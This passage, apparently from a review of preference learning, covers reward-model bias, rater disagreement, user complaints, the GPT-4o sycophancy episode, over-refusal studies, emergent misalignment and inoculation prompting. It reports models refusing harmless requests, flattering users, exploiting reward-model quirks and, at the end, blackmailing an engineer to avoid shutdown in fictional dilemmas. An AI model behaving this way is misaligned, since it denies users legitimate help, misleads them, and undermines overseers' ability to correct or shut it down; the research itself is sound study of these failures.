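Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it to another attribute. The developer also has to examine what a language model writes after training with the corrected reward model and measure attributes that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence that a bias was gone.

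### Separate scores for separate attributes

Raters can also score each attribute separately. *HelpSteer* (2023) collected ratings of 37,120 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues collected the same five scores for 21,362 responses, with at least three raters per response. They trained a reward model to predict all five scores, and it reached 92.0% on RewardBench, the best result at the time. They argue that having to predict verbosity separately makes a reward model less likely to mistake length for quality.

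Helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. The low correlation with verbosity suggests that these raters did not reward length for its own sake. The scores for correctness and helpfulness are so similar that having both adds little information.

Wang and colleagues think correctness became decisive because nearly all the responses were coherent. Another possibility is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of particular attributes. A rater who likes an answer may assume that it is correct. The correlation fits both explanations, so the attribute scores, like the overall verdicts they were meant to clarify, don't show which quality decided the rater's preference. To separate the explanations, raters would have to score answers that are correct but unhelpful, such as an accurate reply to a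 question the traveler didn't ask. The low correlation for verbosity doesn't rule out a halo effect, because longer answers aren't necessarily better, so a rater who likes an answer has no reason to raise or lower its verbosity score.

Other studies suggest that a rater's impression of one quality does affect their scores for others. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) warns that people can mistake fluent text for truthful text. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found that scores for reviews and profiles varied less when workers judged several criteria at once, a likely sign of a halo effect.

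The problem can be much worse with AI judges. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 score several attributes of a summary in one reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human scores. Newer judges may do better, but any language model that writes its scores one after another predicts each score partly from the earlier ones. Asking about each attribute in a separate prompt would avoid this.

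Leakage also limits methods such as MRTPO, which uses a separate verdict from each judge to decide which tokens to blame. If every score mostly reflects one overall impression, separating the scores helps little.

### Reasons missing from the list

The ratings that Chen and colleagues reanalyzed come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), whose participants scored how much each of seven attributes, including being factual, well written and safe, had influenced their choice. Length had the strongest association with the ratings but wasn't on the list, so the attribute scores can't show how much it influenced participants' choices.

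Participants also tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative, so someone swayed by length might have sincerely named factuality as her reason. In the reanalysis, the standardized association between naming an attribute as a reason and thinking that the response did well on it was 0.55. The associations between the reasons people named and measurable features of the text, including length, were all below 0.05.

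A halo effect can't fully explain this, because each reason was related mainly to the impression of the same attribute and only weakly to impressions of the others. But participants reported their impressions and reasons together after the conversation, so they may have adjusted one to match the other.

*PersonaFeedback* (2025) examined people's choices between responses tailored to particular users. A reward model estimated the five *HelpSteer2* scores for each response, and these correlated little with the choices. Scores from people would be stronger evidence, but the result is plausible because none of the five attributes measures whether a response suits a particular user. There is also no attribute for the traveler's possible objection that the answer left out coca leaves.

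### Reasons in people's own words

People who write their own reasons aren't limited to the options on a list. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested how much such reasons can help when they are accurate. In their opening example, a person always prefers a robot arm that picks up a large red box to one that picks up a small blue box. A reward model could learn from this to favor red boxes. Adding "because it picks up the large box" makes clear that the preference is about size.

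Their method represents the robot's movement as a list of numbers $\phi$ and the written reason as another list $\psi$ of the same length. It then splits the movement into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

If $\phi$ is (3, 4) and $\psi$ is (1, 0), the part of $\phi$ along $\psi$ is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). Training makes the part along $\psi$ account for the preference and limits how much the remainder can contribute.

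They tested this on two simulated pushing tasks. In the first, the preferred movements always had a blue background and the others a gray one, and in the second the colors were the other way around. They then swapped the colors and measured how often each reward model picked the better movement:

| Training | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences from one task | 23% | 11% |
| Preferences from both tasks | 37% | 23% |
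| Preferences and reasons from both tasks | 79% | 90% |

Without reasons, the reward models did much worse than guessing, so they were evidently relying on the background. In a separate test with colored cubes, giving reasons for only a quarter of the preferences preserved most of the benefit. Accuracy after a color swap was 78%, compared with 82% when every preference had a reason and 60% when none did.

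No people took part in these experiments. The researchers generated both the preferences and the reasons from information in the simulator, so the reasons generally named something that had made one movement better. The results therefore show the value of accurate reasons, but don't show whether people can supply them.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt people's explanations of why they rejected a response. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. On four trials each, the page that asked for an explanation secretly presented the rejected response as their choice. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant, shown the rejected answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised it as "specific and accurate" and cited a detail that appeared only in that answer. Some other explanations fit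 the original choice, and some were too vague to fit either response in particular.

The undetected explanations were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, so a developer couldn't use length or writing time to filter them out. The experiment doesn't show that people's ordinary reasons are false, since people normally explain choices they made. Many of the choices may also have been close, because participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. But if people can easily justify a choice they didn't make, a convincing explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice.

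People can also overlook the real cause of their choices. Wu describes a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Written comments contain some information about people's tastes. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. The relative importance that participants assigned to the seven listed attributes did not predict the weight they gave length. However, comments about a conversation had no detectable relation to how much weight participants gave length when rating that same conversation. Adding the comments to a model that predicted people's choices raised its accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. The true benefit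 could be larger, because the automatic coding caught only about a fifth of the requests for shorter or longer responses.

A developer can still use a stated reason to choose which quality to test. If the traveler writes that the answer was patronizing, the developer can compare two versions that differ only in tone. If other travelers reject both equally often, tone probably isn't what puts most of them off, although it may be what annoyed her.

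## What raters and users have rejected in practice

Developers rarely have controlled pairs of responses for every quality they care about. They mostly have records of people choosing between responses, pressing feedback buttons and complaining. Several teams have studied these records to find out what people were rejecting.

### Why raters disagree

When two raters compare the same responses and reject different ones, the texts alone can't explain both verdicts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in two datasets where several people judged each pair. Not counting pairs in which every preference was slight, raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

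The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset, and three of them labeled 50 more from each to check that they applied the list consistently. One disagreement can have several causes, so the shares overlap:

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
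| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing or answering | 5% | 4% |

In one ambiguous request, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other imitates a command prompt and waits for input. Raters will reject one or the other depending on how they interpret the request.

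Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differing tastes and needs, and a minority from errors. This is plausible, but they assigned the causes by reading the responses, without asking the raters. Two responses to the same prompt often differ in length, so length can look like the cause of a disagreement even when it isn't.

A response can also score well overall despite a false claim. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared overall scores with ten kinds of error that people had marked in the same responses. Refusals had the strongest relation to the overall score, while factual errors and inconsistencies had a much weaker one.

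*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, separates random variation, such as a slip, from systematic variation, such as a rater's lasting preference for short answers. Random variation does fairly little harm to training. When Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of chat responses, a reward model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair matched 71.0% of unanimous verdicts. A reward model trained only on unanimous verdicts matched 70.9%, and an untrained one matched 66.8%. But this test leaves out every pair on which people's tastes differ.

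Zhang and colleagues found that when raters disagreed about which of two responses was better, standard reward models favored one about as decisively as when raters agreed. This happened even when the training data included every rater's verdict. A language model trained on those reward models' scores learns to satisfy one group of raters as if everyone agreed with them.

### Complaints in chat logs

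Outside paid rating work, people often reject a response in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled user feedback by hand in two sets of conversations. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 conversations from WildChat, which records everyday use of a free chatbot, and in 43 of 74 from LMSYS, where people mainly go to compare models. Most feedback was negative, including rephrased requests, requests for missing details, and remarks that the response was wrong, with or without a correction.

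*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for WildChat. A language model labeled 10,000 follow-up messages, rating 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. The definitions probably explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues counted many messages that express no explicit dissatisfaction, such as a request to label the y-axis of a plot. Automatic detection can also miss a lot of feedback. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked. However, Peng and colleagues used a newer model and found its positive and negative labels mostly accurate.

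The 1% figure doesn't mean that hardly anyone was satisfied, since a satisfied user can just move on to the next request.

Few complaints concerned refusals, which made up less than 3% of responses whether users complained, praised the response or did neither. Praise was sometimes a worse guide than complaints. In LMSYS, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic and less well written than average. When Liu and colleagues read them, they found many users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused.

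Many complaints also express a preference the user hadn't mentioned. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it isn't vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model decide which complaints should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. It picked 47.9% of them, and a person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86%. So about half the complaints were poor grounds for changing the model's general behavior, even if the user had good reason to complain.

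### Whether training on complaints helped

Liu and colleagues compared several ways to use the logs. One was KTO, which uses only whether the feedback was positive or negative. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for a weaker model to imitate, either from the user's request alone or with the user's complaint as well. These are the results for WildChat, where higher scores are better:

| Training | Vicuna-7B, short questions | Vicuna-7B, harder questions | Mistral-7B, short questions | Mistral-7B, harder questions |
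|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also use the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the text of the complaint worked best on short questions, but on harder ones it did worse than ignoring the text. The harder questions usually state exactly what the user wants, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Random requests worked about as well as requests that had led to complaints, so much of the improvement apparently came from imitating a stronger model.

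Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such tests underrate feedback. They planted errors in good responses, such as swapping cause and effect, and had models revise the responses with and without a complaint about the error. A small model fixed 43% of the errors without the complaint and 78% with it. A larger model went from 86% to 96%. On 1,000 real complaints, the small model went from 26% to 53% and the larger one from 70% to 89%. But a language model decided what counted as fixed, and on the real complaints it agreed only weakly with a person (Cohen's kappa of 0.24), so the planted errors provide stronger evidence.

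Among real complaints where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an automatic judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the small one. The judge was given the original request but not the complaint, so it could easily miss what the user had wanted. These experiments show that complaints help a model revise a particular response, which is easier than learning a general lesson from them.

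*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain from training on pairs of responses. The loser in each pair was a response that had dissatisfied a user, and the winner was a new response written by the current model. The trained 7-billion-parameter model improved on the starting model by up to 6.23% on WildBench, the same set of harder questions. Nobody had approved the new responses, so the method relies on them usually being better than the ones users disliked.

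Peng and colleagues trained reward models on 186,000 labeled exchanges from WildChat, and these did about as well as conventional reward models on several standard tests. They first had to correct 572 examples, 0.3% of the data, in which users had complained about justified refusals. Without this correction, their 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy at favoring proper refusals dropped from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at favoring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The few hundred unjustified complaints had apparently trained the model to score refusals lower in general.

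The opposite mistake is to read a rejection as approval. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model shopped for simulated users and learned from attempts that seemed to have satisfied them. Some users gave up but thanked the model warmly, even though it had bought nothing. In three of five runs, the model learned from one to three such conversations on the first night, scored between 0 and 3 on its test the next day, and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 scored by a version given the true outcomes.

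### The SEAL audit

Reward models don't reproduce all the verdicts in their training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model from OpenAssistant and the 160,800 HH-RLHF comparisons that were part of its training data. In 26% of the pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the response the human had rejected.

That percentage covers all the pairs in the dataset. In their abstract, Revel and colleagues describe it as applying to portions of the data where a language model disagreed with the human verdicts, but their definition and results don't include that condition. They also scored the pairs with an earlier version of the reward model that had not trained on HH-RLHF:

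| Agreement with the human verdict | Share of all pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |

The 26% that the reward model got wrong is the sum of the last two rows, and it matches the 26% in the second row only by coincidence. The last column covers only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo judged one response more helpful or harmless, which excludes the 73% of the dataset where it found no difference.

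The 26% is not an estimate of how often people reject the wrong response. Even a perfect reward model would disagree with some human verdicts, because those verdicts are noisy. The humans may often have been wrong in the third row, where agreement is low. Revel and colleagues find signs of noisy labels, and many pairs seemed nearly indistinguishable when they read them. But the two models could also share a bias, or the reward model, which has only 435 million parameters, could be too weak to detect differences that the raters noticed.

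### Rejections based on mistaken beliefs

A rater can only judge what she believes a response contains. Standard training treats this auxiliary assumption about the rater as settled, but Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make it part of the mathematics. Let $\lambda_i(y)$ be how strongly response $y$ actually has feature $i$, $\epsilon_i(y)$ how strongly the rater believes it does, and $R_i$ how much she values that feature. The response's true value to her and the verdict she gives are

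$$G(y) = \sum_i \lambda_i(y)\,R_i, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(y) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(y)\,R_i.$$

Suppose the traveler values each useful piece of advice at +1 and each false claim at −3. An accurate answer gives her two useful pieces of advice and mentions that coca leaves don't prevent altitude sickness. Its true value to her is 2. But she believes coca leaves work, so she counts that claim as false and scores the answer 2 − 3 = −1. She scores another answer 1 because it has one useful piece of advice and nothing she disputes.

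If a developer assumes that the rater read both answers correctly, only the advice can explain these scores. If each piece of advice is worth $a$, then $2a$ should equal −1 and $a$ should equal 1. The least-squares fit is $a = -0.2$, so good advice appears slightly harmful. If the developer knows what the rater believes, the equations become $2a + b = -1$ and $a = 1$, where $b$ is the value of a false claim. This gives the correct values, $a = 1$ and $b = -3$. The developer can then give the accurate answer its true value of 2, even though the rater rejected it.

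Lang and Forré's own examples concern faults that people miss. In one, an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code, and none of the other code she sees has such a flaw. Her feedback is then compatible with any value for security flaws, including a positive one. Adding one example in which she notices the flaw solves the problem. More generally, feedback determines the true values if the actual features of every possible response are a weighted sum of the features she perceived in the examples:

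$$\lambda(y) = \sum_o Z_{yo}\,\epsilon(o).$$

The sum runs over the examples $o$ that she judged, and the $Z_{yo}$ can be any numbers.

It is hard to find out what the rater believed. The theory assumes exact numerical verdicts and known beliefs, and a thumbs-down provides neither. Lang and Forré prove that a less exact model of her beliefs can be sufficient if it is flexible enough to include the true model and still leaves no ambiguity. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models but have not tested this.

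### Rejection as a message

Training methods treat a rejection as a punishment to avoid, but the person may mean it as information. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman, Littman and Austerweil (2019) compared these two accounts of how people teach. Under the first, people choose rewards so that a learner who maximizes them will end up behaving correctly. Under the second, people use rewards and punishments to signal what they want and expect the learner to infer the rest.

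People give different feedback when they mean it as a reward than when they mean it as communication. For example, someone training a dog to walk to a door might praise every step forward and hardly punish steps back. A dog that only wanted praise could then walk back and forth forever, but one that understood the praise as "yes, that way" would go to the door. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use feedback as communication.

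People in those experiments were teaching, whereas someone who presses thumbs-down may just be annoyed and expect nobody to read it. Typed complaints are easier to interpret. The user who wants a label on the y-axis is asking for one specific change, and the plot may otherwise be perfect. Recording the message as a score of 0 discards that information and penalizes the whole response. When Liu and colleagues kept the content of complaints, their models did better on short questions but worse on harder ones, so a developer also has to work out which requests a message applies to.

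### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and users soon noticed that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

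OpenAI's update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and data freshness, among others. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift, but it didn't blame the feedback alone. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

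OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the same kind of feedback influenced both the training and the decision to release. If people tend to approve of flattery in the moment, these trials will make a flattering model look better.

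OpenAI faced Duhem's problem here, because several changes might have caused the one bad result. A direct test of the ratings' effect would be to retrain the model without them, change nothing else, and measure how sycophantic it became. OpenAI's two accounts report no such test, so they support the view that the ratings contributed but don't establish how much.

### Meta's account from 2026

In a March 2026 report on Meta's chat characters, Nie and colleagues explain why they decided against using predicted thumbs-up ratings and similar signals directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. They found four problems:

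- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The predictor therefore favors long answers over useful questions.
- Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them or saying good night. The predictor therefore learns to favor flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to the trouble with ChatGPT.
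- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. The predictor can score well by recognizing the activity without judging the response.
- The predictor relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

In the first two cases, credit for a whole conversation goes to whichever response came last.

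Nie and colleagues also describe a failed release. Their twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal traffic. In a trial with real users, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. They attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning that training had exploited quirks of the reward model, and don't single out thumbs ratings as the cause.

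### Causes that records cannot establish

Records like these can't establish why people rejected a response, because users choose their own prompts and decide whether to give feedback. If complaints are more common after long answers, the length may have annoyed people, or difficult questions may have led to both long answers and mistakes.

A chatbot can start using more emojis even when the reward model cannot reward them directly. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, yet the average number per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Developers often blame the reward model for excessive emojis, but Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. That is reasonable, though the reward model might also have favored a cheerful tone that tends to come with emojis. Removing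 emojis from the earlier messages as well would help to separate the two explanations.

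## Experiments on how models generalize from ambiguous feedback

Even if a developer knows that the traveler rejected the Cusco answer for telling her that a marathon runner like her really needn't fret, many rules would make that sentence less likely. They lead to different behavior only in new cases:

| Rule the model might learn | Behavior in a new case |
|---|---|
| Avoid the phrase "needn't fret" | Makes the same false claim in other words |
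| Avoid the topic of fitness | Dodges a direct question about whether training helps |
| Avoid a condescending tone | Makes the false claim politely |
| Stop being an assistant that gives medical advice | Sends someone with mild sunburn to a doctor |
| Don't claim that fitness prevents altitude sickness | Corrects a hiker who believes that it does |

"Rule" is a loose term here, because training changes a model's parameters without producing a written rule. The model's later behavior may fit one row of the table, several or none. To find out which, researchers have to train a model on feedback that fits several rules, then test it in cases where those rules imply different behavior. Most experiments of this kind use demonstrations, which are example responses for the model to imitate, and few use rejections. Results from demonstrations may not apply to rejections, because a rejection discourages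 one response without showing the model what the developer wants instead.

### Rejected phrases

The clearest case of "avoid this phrase" is *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), which tried to stop models from overusing certain words. When Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, writes stories, it uses the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. The researchers listed between 2,000 and 8,000 such words and phrases and found the places where the model began to write one. At each place, the training data mark the single token at fault as rejected and list alternatives as preferred. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, "Elara" is rejected and names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" are preferred.

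Direct preference optimization (DPO) on this data made the listed phrases 80 to 82% less common. It also lowered the quality of the model's writing by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, according to an AI judge, and made its vocabulary less varied. When a program instead backed up and picked another word each time a listed phrase appeared, all the phrases disappeared and the quality score rose slightly, so the harm from DPO came from other changes the training made.

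Paech and colleagues designed a more targeted penalty. It raises several alternatives at once, discourages changes to the scores of all other tokens, and stops pushing when an alternative is far enough ahead. If $\Delta$ is the alternative's lead over the rejected token and $m$ is the desired lead, the weight on the push is

$$w = \min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ \frac{m-\Delta}{m}\right\}\right\}.$$

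With a desired lead of 2 points, the weight is 0.75 when the lead is 0.5 and zero once the lead reaches 2. This method made the phrases 83 to 92% less common and kept writing quality within 1% of the original model's. The same rejections therefore produced different behavior under different training methods, even though both methods were told exactly where the fault was. The tests measured overall quality, so they don't show which rule the DPO model had learned. It might, for example, have started avoiding other names that begin like "Elara".

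### Feedback meant for some situations only

People often want a correction to apply only in some situations. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested 100 written instructions of this kind in *RLVF*. One asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. That instruction should change the response to "Write a basic Queue class in Python", but not the response to a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular or when the Haitian revolution began.

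For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote prompts where the instruction applied. A 7-billion-parameter model answered them, then revised its answers to follow the instruction. DPO training then used the revised answers as preferred and the originals as rejected. Because the instruction applied to every prompt, the data fit both the intended rule and a rule of never explaining anything.

The researchers then compared the trained model with the original. The first column below shows how much better the trained model followed the instruction where it should, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second shows how much its behavior changed where it should have stayed the same, on a scale from 0 to 1.

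| Method | Improvement where the instruction applied | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on original and revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Imitation of the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitation, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| No training, instruction placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |

We can't compare the two columns directly, because a gain on one prompt cancels an equal loss on another in the first column, while both count as changes in the second. So the top row doesn't prove that the model followed the instruction more often in the wrong places than in the right ones.

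The first two rows are easier to interpret because both methods used the same prompts and revised answers. Adding the rejected answers made the model follow the instruction less well and change its behavior more elsewhere. But Stephan and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, which may have suited imitation better than DPO.

DPO worked much better when the model was also trained to imitate examples of what not to change. These were the original model's answers to unrelated prompts and to prompts that only resembled the relevant ones. With this added training, the model changed much less where the instruction didn't apply and followed it better where it did. The second improvement is surprising because the examples don't show how to follow the instruction. Perhaps DPO alone had damaged the model's answers in general, and imitating its original answers prevented that.

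The last row involves no training. The model read the instruction and could have ignored it where it was irrelevant, but still applied it too widely. So models can generalize badly even from clear feedback in plain words.

### Refusal of harmless requests

Safety training is a larger test of whether models learn the rules "avoid this topic" and "stop being this kind of assistant". Developers want models to refuse harmful requests, but trained models often refuse harmless ones too, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that three models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely looked harmful. In one of the models, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. The paper's explanation is that an update on one prompt also affects any prompt that the model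 represents similarly.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested what a model learns from training on refusals. They trained a version of Llama 3 that refuses very little to imitate refusals of harmful requests. They then used GPT-4o to make the same requests harmless while changing as little else as possible. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office became a request for how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office legally and securely. A model that had learned to refuse only harmful requests would answer the second version.

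The model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. This result isn't very informative, because refusing everything fits a dataset that contains only refusals. In another run, helpful answers to general requests carried 80% of the training weight, so refusing everything fit the data badly, but the model still refused 71% of the harmless versions.

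The researchers also paraphrased the harmless versions more and more loosely. The loosest version of the filing cabinet request asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office environment. The second model refused 45% of these, up from 2% before training. Its refusals thus depended partly on how closely a request resembled the harmful ones, even when the request was harmless.

Xue and colleagues conclude that training links refusal to harmless parts of harmful requests, such as "create a video" or "Can you help me". They propose using the harmless versions themselves as training examples, with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these matched requests with about 22,000 general ones from a dataset called Alpaca:

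| Test | Before training | General requests added | Matched requests added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused database tasks | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused everyday requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused harmless requests that look harmful | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Answered harmful requests | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Training with the matched requests greatly reduced unnecessary refusals, though the model still refused many more everyday requests than it had before training. It also answered harmful requests more often than the model trained with general requests. A program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so it could have missed refusals that were worded differently.

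The 95.8% figure is the most revealing because school mathematics has almost nothing in common with stealing documents, so links between refusal and harmless phrases can't easily explain it. More likely, the model learned to tell the two training sets apart by style and refused whatever didn't resemble Alpaca. Harm was only one of many differences between the sets. With matched requests, harm is nearly the only difference left, so the model can no longer use style to decide what to refuse. Reward models with confounded attributes have much the same problem, and controlled pairs help there too.

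All of these models learned from demonstrations of refusal. If a developer instead penalized harmful answers, more rules would be consistent with the feedback, because the penalty wouldn't show whether to refuse, change the subject or give a safer answer.

### Equally good models that behave differently

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this general problem underspecification. They trained copies of the same image classifier on the same labeled examples, a form of demonstration, changing only the random starting point. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images but differed much more on altered ones, such as pixelated pictures. Models with the same data, design and training method can therefore learn different rules. An experiment that trains only one model can't show whether the feedback or chance decided which rule it learned.

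Training on a narrow task can also change a model's character. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained on demonstrations of insecure code also became more likely to express hostility to humanity in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on nearly identical code without the security flaws didn't have this effect.

Insecure code is harmful, but training examples that are merely odd can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training GPT-4.1 on answers that express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers with popular tastes caused no misalignment. The model had apparently learned something much broader than a taste in music, about the sort of character who expresses unpopular tastes.

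The training in this experiment encouraged the narrow behavior, whereas a rejection discourages a response. The result shows that training on one kind of response can change an assistant's broader character, but it doesn't show that a thumbs-down has the same effect.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues found an easy way, called inoculation prompting, to limit how far unwanted behavior generalizes. During training, they add an instruction asking for the behavior they don't want the model to learn, then remove the instruction when they use the model.

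In their simplest example, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The two traits always occurred together, so the examples didn't show whether the developer wanted Spanish, capitals or both. The model learned both, even for unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When they included "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish without capitals. The training answers were the same in all three cases.

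The instruction makes the Spanish answers probable before training, so the model has little left to learn from the fact that they are in Spanish. Without it, training can make those answers more probable only by giving the model a general tendency to speak Spanish. When a model is trained to imitate a token to which it assigns probability $p$, training raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction reduces this factor from 0.99 to 0.05. The prompt doesn't ask for capital letters, so training still has to make those more probable.

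Several tests support this account. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating and unpopular tastes. For insecure code, a more specific instruction saying that the model's code often has subtle errors also worked. A similar instruction that didn't mention errors had no such effect, so the instruction's meaning matters.

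In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. The name "Alice" can't account for capital letters in a response until the model associates Alice with capitals.

A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a similar test in which a model was trained on playful, brief responses. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with a neutral prompt but hardly any briefer. In one case, training reduced a trait, which fits the same account because the prompt had drawn out that trait more strongly than the training responses showed it.

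Inoculation has limits. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also interfered somewhat with learning to use capitals. Inoculation made models trained on insecure code less likely to misbehave broadly, but they could still do so when a later prompt told them that they write insecure code.

These experiments used demonstrations, and the method may work differently with rejections. In the objective that Zhu and colleagues studied, a penalty pushes down the chosen token in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A prompt that raised $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5 would increase that factor from 0.0099 to 0.25. Asking for a fault could therefore strengthen a penalty on that fault, though the effect might be limited to prompts that ask for it.

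### Training on cases and training on reasons

The most detailed comparison of training data comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude is working on its own with a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. The other dilemmas test whether the model will sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

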